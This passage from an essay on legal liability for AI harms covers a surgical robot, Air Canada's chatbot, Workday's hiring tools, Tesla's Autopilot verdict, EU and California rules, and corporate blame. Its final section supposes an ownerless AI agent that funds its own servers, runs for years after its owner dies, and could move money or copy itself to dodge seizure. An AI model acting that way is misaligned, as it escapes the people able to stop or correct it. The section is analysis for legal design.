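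The manufacturer should also be able to show that it tested the robot's behaviour in realistic operations. Yee and colleagues compared versions of their model and found that retraining more of the part that interprets images reduced its average error on recorded movements from 0.152 to 0.142. But in simulated operations, the share of runs in which an instrument strained dangerously against its entry point rose from 6% to 69%, a large difference even with only 16 runs of each version. A manufacturer that looked only at the error on recordings would have chosen the most dangerous version.

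If the manufacturer tested the robot thoroughly and had a good reason for leaving out the pause, and the hospital and the surgeon were just as careful, then nobody deserves blame for the cut. The patient still needs someone to pay for repairing the injury, and the surgeon is a poor choice, since she neither designed the robot nor profits from selling it.

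## The company and its owner

A patient who cannot fairly blame the surgeon will usually blame the companies behind the robot next. A company that uses a trained model chose to use it, profits from it, can change or withdraw it, and can usually afford to pay for the harm. A court can establish all of this without finding out why the model produced a particular output. OQ, for example, could name both companies involved in her refusal.

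These facts justify different demands. The company's choice to use a model is a reason to blame it if it chose carelessly. Its profit and ability to pay are reasons to make it pay for the harm even if it took every care. Its power to change the model is a reason to insist that it fix the model.

### Who the owner is

People who say a company's owner should answer for its AI may mean any of four parties. Suppose a corporation lends money using the small loan network.

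| Party | What they control | What they can usually lose if the corporation has to pay |
|---|---|---|
| The corporation | The network and its use | All its assets |
| Shareholders | Who sits on the board | The value of their shares |
| Directors | Policy, including whether anyone monitors the network | Their seats |
| The credit manager | The cut-off, the tests and the staffing | The job |

A corporation is a legal person, so it can own property, sign contracts and defend a lawsuit. The corporation owns the network, and its shareholders own only their shares. In a large company, many shareholders are pension savers who have never heard of the network.

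Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose only what they invested. This holds even for a shareholder everybody would call the owner. Aron Salomon, a London boot manufacturer, sold his business to a company in which he held 20,001 of the 20,007 shares and his family held the rest. When the company failed, its liquidator tried to make him pay its debts, and in 1897 the House of Lords refused. Courts make exceptions when people abuse the arrangement, for example by setting up a company to escape a duty they already have. Someone who trades without forming a company has no limited liability.

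Limited liability lets people invest in a business without risking their homes. It also lets a company expose other people to harm that it could never afford to compensate them for. If the lender owes $10 million in damages and has only $4 million, the people it harmed lose the other $6 million unless insurance covers it.

Directors and managers are personally liable for wrongs they commit themselves, but not merely for holding their posts. A credit manager who falsified the network's test results could be liable for fraud alongside the corporation. Directors owe most of their duties to the corporation, not to its customers. In Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, directors who make no good-faith effort to monitor the company's central risks may have to compensate the company. A refused applicant would receive none of that compensation.

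Criminal law occasionally goes further. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain, over rats in a Baltimore food warehouse. Park had delegated sanitation, but he had the authority to fix the problem and knew that the same arrangements had already failed at another warehouse. He was fined $250. The rule comes from food and drug law, which also covers medical devices, so in principle the head of a company that makes surgical robots could be prosecuted under it. There is no general equivalent for lenders or employers.

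### Three legal routes to the company

The patient whose bile duct the robot cut could sue in three main ways, though the details vary between countries.

In a negligence claim, the patient must prove that the manufacturer was careless and that this caused her injury. She doesn't need to know why the scissors swung sideways if the manufacturer's records show that nobody tested the robot on scarred tissue. But she also has to show that proper tests would have led to a safer robot, and an expert may have to run those tests to find out. The manufacturer can also use the robot's opacity to argue that nobody could reasonably have foreseen the swing.

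To hold the hospital vicariously liable, she must prove that an employee wronged her in the course of the job. If the surgeon works for the hospital and carelessly lets the ten-second pause run out, the hospital pays, and the robot's weights hardly matter. If the robot never paused and the surgeon did nothing wrong, no employee has wronged her, so the hospital is not vicariously liable. A court could treat the robot as if it were an employee, but it would then have to decide what counts as carelessness in a robot.

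Under strict product liability, an injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. American courts commonly ask whether a design was less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm. The second test can work well for opaque systems, because the patient can point to the missing pause without explaining the model's weights. Her case would be much harder if the only possible improvement were a better-trained model, because she would need evidence that someone could have trained one.

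Courts sometimes let a claimant infer a defect from the accident itself. As Rabb (2026) reports in *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On*, a Florida appeals court upheld a $103 million award against Ford over a modified Mustang that exploded. This inference is less useful against a trained model. Cars do not normally explode, but even a good model makes some errors, so one wrong output does not show that the model is defective.

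### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes it much easier to hold AI makers strictly liable. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, while a 1985 directive still governs older ones. Software counts as a product whether it runs on a device or over the internet, and its developer counts as a manufacturer.

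Suppose the robot that cut the bile duct is new enough for the directive to apply. Once the patient presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results, in a form she can understand. The judge can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who sees them. If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the robot was defective. It must presume the same if the robot did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent such injuries, including a requirement to keep logs, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

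Even if the manufacturer hands over everything, the patient may still be unable to explain what went wrong. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that the product was defective or that the defect caused her injury, she need only show that whatever she cannot prove is likely. This creates a presumption, which the manufacturer can try to rebut. The directive mentions machine learning as a possible source of such difficulty, and she does not have to explain how the system works.

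The lighter standard of proof will help claimants most in countries where courts normally demand a high degree of probability. It may add little in a country such as Ireland, where a civil claimant already needs to show only that something is more likely than not.

The directive also covers cases like Matthias's lift, which changed its own settings after the sale. According to an introductory passage, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". A manufacturer is normally not liable for a defect that arises after the sale, but is liable if the defect comes from software still under the manufacturer's control.

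A manufacturer has one defence that may matter for AI. It can avoid liability by proving that the most advanced knowledge available at the time could not have revealed the defect, regardless of what its own engineers knew.

Manufacturers will also find it harder to shift the cost to an overseer. A user's lapse of concentration can count as foreseeable misuse, and warnings cannot make an unsafe product safe. If a defective car and an inattentive driver together injure a pedestrian, the manufacturer owes the pedestrian full compensation, though national law may let it recover some of the money from the driver. Only the injured person's own fault can reduce the compensation.

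None of this would have helped OQ, because the directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of personal data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. It is also aimed at manufacturers and importers, so it does not apply to a hospital that only uses a robot, unless the hospital built the system for itself or substantially modified it.

Each member state has until 9 December 2026 to write the rules into national law. The rules must be largely uniform across countries, but governments can keep or introduce exceptions to the defence about undiscoverable defects, and national law sets the amount of compensation for pain and suffering. Under EU law, a person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, so a patient in a country that missed the deadline would have to rely on existing national law, which its courts should read in line with the directive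 as far as they can.

### California's ban on blaming the machine

California has taken a much smaller step. *Civil Code section 1714.46*, passed as AB 316 and in effect since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing in court that the AI did so autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts presents this rule as following from the IBM maxim, with accountability passing to whoever built, modified or deployed the system.

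AB 316 bars developers from pleading that the model acted by itself, but it does not create a new claim or ease the burden of proof. Californians could already sue over a "want of ordinary care or skill", in the words of the summary in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025). Defendants can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability, so a developer can plead that nobody could have foreseen what the model did. In a negligence case, that defence preserves much of Matthias's argument.

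Defendants can also still present evidence that other people were at fault, so a company can blame the employee who was watching the model. AB 316 does nothing to prevent this moral crumple zone, and may even encourage it by stopping companies from blaming the model itself.

Connecticut has a similar rule for employment. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that since 1 October 2026 an employer there cannot defend itself against a discrimination claim by pointing to its use of an automated tool. The state's human rights commission may consider an employer's bias testing, but testing does not guarantee protection.

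### Air Canada's chatbot

Air Canada tried something close to the autonomy defence in a small case in British Columbia. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. According to an answer from the airline's chatbot, travellers could buy a ticket and apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Moffatt did so, and the airline refused the refund because its policy did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the real policy.

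In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Civil Resolution Tribunal member Christopher Rivers understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that customers need not check one part of a website against another. In February 2024 he ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

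Air Canada provided no information about how the chatbot worked, but Rivers did not need it, because he could compare the chatbot's answer with the airline's policy and see that they conflicted. Formally, he found that the airline had been careless, but he had no evidence of what it had done to keep the chatbot accurate, so the result was close to strict liability. That seems fair for a company that publishes false information about its own prices. A medical diagnosis would be harder to judge this way, because there may be no published correct answer to compare it with.

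Business Law Today notes that the order is not a court decision. It does not bind any court, in Canada or elsewhere, although it is often treated as a precedent.

### Workday and its customers' hiring decisions

In *Mobley v. Workday*, the defendant supplies recruitment software to employers, who make the final hiring decisions. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used the software, and all of them rejected him. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection less than an hour later. He alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

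Workday replied that it only supplies software and is not an employer. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. American discrimination law counts an employer's agents as employers, and a company cannot escape the law by handing its hiring to somebody else. Lin rejected a second theory, that Workday was an employment agency.

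According to Mondaq, Lin accepted that suppliers of spreadsheets and email programs would not count as agents, because employers have not delegated responsibility to those programs. Workday's tools, by contrast, allegedly did a recruiter's job by rejecting some applicants and recommending others. Lin imagined a supplier that secretly programmed its software to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers would not know, so unless the supplier were liable, the law might not hold anyone liable for intentional discrimination. Epstein Becker Green, a law firm, quotes her warning that treating software and human decision-makers differently could "potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era".

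Many of the claims rest on disparate impact, meaning that a practice disproportionately excludes a protected group, regardless of intent. For these claims, the applicants therefore do not have to trace a rejection to a person's prejudice or particular model weights. They need figures that show how the tools treated different groups, and these have been hard to get. According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the court ruled in June 2026 that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data. The ruling also denies the applicants some of the best evidence of what Workday knew.

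That month Workday also lost its argument that, under California law, its liability as an agent must depend on its customers' liability. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Lin held a supplier can be directly liable for its own part in the hiring. If this view prevails, a supplier could not defend itself by showing that each customer had acted innocently.

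On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to stop the applicants from suing as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the filings. More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim, and Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of them. It also says that recruiters and managers at each employer decide whom to reject, which would mean that the human in the loop works for the employer and not for Workday.

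Workday adds that applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features had no effect, because most job applications fail anyway. We would need to know whether older applicants failed more often at the 112 employers. But Workday also says that the data the parties exchanged contain no ages, and the applicants still have to prove their claim. The court will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. It has not yet decided whether the tools discriminated against anyone.

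### A divided verdict against Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee drove a Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles an hour while bending down to look for a dropped phone. The car hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt. The car had Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance software, which requires the driver to watch the road.

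In August 2025 a jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a crash involving Autopilot. The plaintiffs had argued that Tesla should not have let drivers use Autopilot on roads for which it was not designed. The jury could judge that choice without examining the software's weights or establishing why it failed to stop the car.

Michigan Public (2025) reports that the jury valued the losses at $129 million and charged Tesla its third, about $43 million. The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than cover a loss, for a total of $243 million. Tesla says that a pre-trial agreement limits the punitive damages to three times its own share of compensation, or $129 million, which would reduce the total to $172 million. The plaintiffs say that the limit is three times all the compensation, or $387 million, so the award stands in full.

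Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending and describes a brief from business groups that object to requiring carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive award.

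Another objection comes from the Washington Legal Foundation's lawyer in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), who argues that punitive damages are for wrongdoing and that the jury held the driver, McGee, mainly responsible, assigning him 67 percent of the fault and Tesla 33 percent. The first point is right, but the second does not settle the matter. McGee's inattention does not make Tesla's conduct any better, and a company with the smaller share of fault may still have behaved outrageously. The appeal should depend on what Tesla knew and chose, not on its share of the fault.

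The driver and the company were both held accountable in this case, whereas after the Uber crash only the operator faced criminal charges. The jury's percentages divide the damages between the driver and the company, but they don't measure how much each was to blame.

### Payment and blame

Some people think compensation is all a victim can reasonably want from a company. It pays for treatment and lost wages and gives the company a reason to take more care. For Moffatt, who lost a few hundred dollars, a refund and a corrected chatbot were probably enough.

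A company can also pay compensation without explaining who was responsible. Under strict liability, it can owe damages without having done anything wrong, and its insurer may pay them. A settlement can end the case before anyone testifies at a trial. *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (IT之家, 2026) describes a settlement over a 2023 crash in California, in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a fire engine, killing the driver and badly injuring his brother. Tesla settled confidentially before a jury could hear the case. The family may well have preferred this to years of appeals, but the public does not learn from a confidential settlement who at Tesla considered the risk acceptable. Sparrow thinks a grieving family is entitled to know that.

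Other philosophers think that a company can deserve blame in its own right, so making it pay can be a way to blame it as well as to cover a loss. In *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007), Philip Pettit argues that we can hold a group responsible if it faces a choice between right and wrong, can judge the options on the evidence, and controls which option it takes. These requirements are versions of the usual conditions of knowledge and control, and a company with a board, records and procedures can often meet them.

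A group can reach a conclusion that none of its members holds, and Pettit's argument depends on this. Suppose a lender's three directors must decide whether to release a model. Under company rules, they vote on three questions and release the model if a majority answers yes to each.

| | Is it accurate enough? | Is it fair enough? | Can staff stop it easily? | Should we release it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
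| First director | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second director | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority on each question | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, under the rules |

The company releases a model that every director thinks it should hold back. Each director answered honestly, so it seems odd to blame any of them for wanting the release. Pettit would say the company itself made the decision and can be blamed for it. This offers an answer to the problem of many hands, because we could blame Epic for its choice of billing codes without knowing which employee made it.

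The directors in the example may still be at fault. Any of them could have noticed the result and asked for another vote, and somebody wrote the rules. Blaming the company is useful when no individual's fault is large enough to account for the harm, but investigators should still ask what the individuals knew. Otherwise, blaming the company protects its managers, just as blaming an overseer can protect the company.

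If a company can deserve blame although it feels nothing, perhaps an AI system can too. Christian List, who developed the theory of group agents with Pettit, explores this parallel in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). An important difference for now is that a company contains people who can hear a complaint, recognise that it is justified and change the policy for that reason, while a credit model can do none of this unless somebody at the company does it first. Still, the parallel weakens Sparrow's claim that we can hold something responsible only if it can suffer, since that would also rule out companies.

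The usual objection to punishing companies is that the fine hurts people who did nothing wrong. Share prices drop, staff lose their jobs and customers may pay more. A shareholder who bought the day before the verdict bears the loss, while one who sold a year earlier keeps the profit from the wrongdoing.

This objection is fairly weak against compensation. Somebody has to bear the loss, and the victim is usually no more at fault than the shareholders, who hoped to profit from the business and can lose only their investment. We can make them pay without blaming them, as we do with a loan guarantor. The objection is stronger against punitive damages, because the victims have already been compensated. A punitive award may still be justified if nothing smaller would change the company's behaviour. But courts and regulators can sometimes use more targeted measures, such as recovering bonuses from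 the managers who made the decision, barring them from similar posts, or ordering the company to change the product.

Making the company pay therefore gives people someone to blame only if the payment is based on a finding that the company chose badly. Even then, people who want to know who made the choice will need the records and testimony.

### AI agents without an owner

All of this assumes there is a company to sue. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI agent that earns enough money to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner has died. If it then causes harm, investigators may be unable to find a responsible person. If volunteers around the world wrote the code, tracing liability to one of them would be even harder.

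One proposed solution comes from maritime law. A ship can do enormous damage while its owner hides behind shell companies in another country. Courts therefore allow a claim against the ship itself, which doesn't require anyone to believe that the ship is conscious or guilty. Officials can seize the ship in port, and if the owner does not come forward and settle the claim, the court can sell it to pay the victims.

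Leibo and colleagues suggest giving some AI agents a similar legal status. A court could then seize an agent's money or order its software to be stopped. The agent would need a stable identity that officials can find, perhaps through registration with an authority or a cryptographic address. Leibo and colleagues see legal personhood as a set of rights and duties that lawmakers can assign separately, so an agent could be subject to sanctions without gaining a right to vote.

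The comparison has limits because a ship is valuable and can be in only one port at a time, while an agent may hold a few hundred dollars, move them in seconds and run as several copies. People could also release agents with almost no money to avoid liability, which is an extreme version of what limited liability already allows. Lawmakers could respond by requiring a deposit or insurance before an agent may trade, and by making the companies that rent it servers check that it has the deposit or insurance. Those companies have known addresses and can switch the agent off.

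The EU's directive would close only part of the gap. A commercial developer counts as the manufacturer no matter who later owns the agent. But claims normally expire ten years after the product reaches the market, and the directive excludes free software that volunteers develop outside any business. If nobody can be held liable, governments may, but need not, set up compensation schemes.

Seizing an agent's money would help compensate its victims, but it would not assign blame to anyone. A person who releases an agent that can act indefinitely, without considering who would stop it, makes a culpable choice, even if they die before it does any harm.
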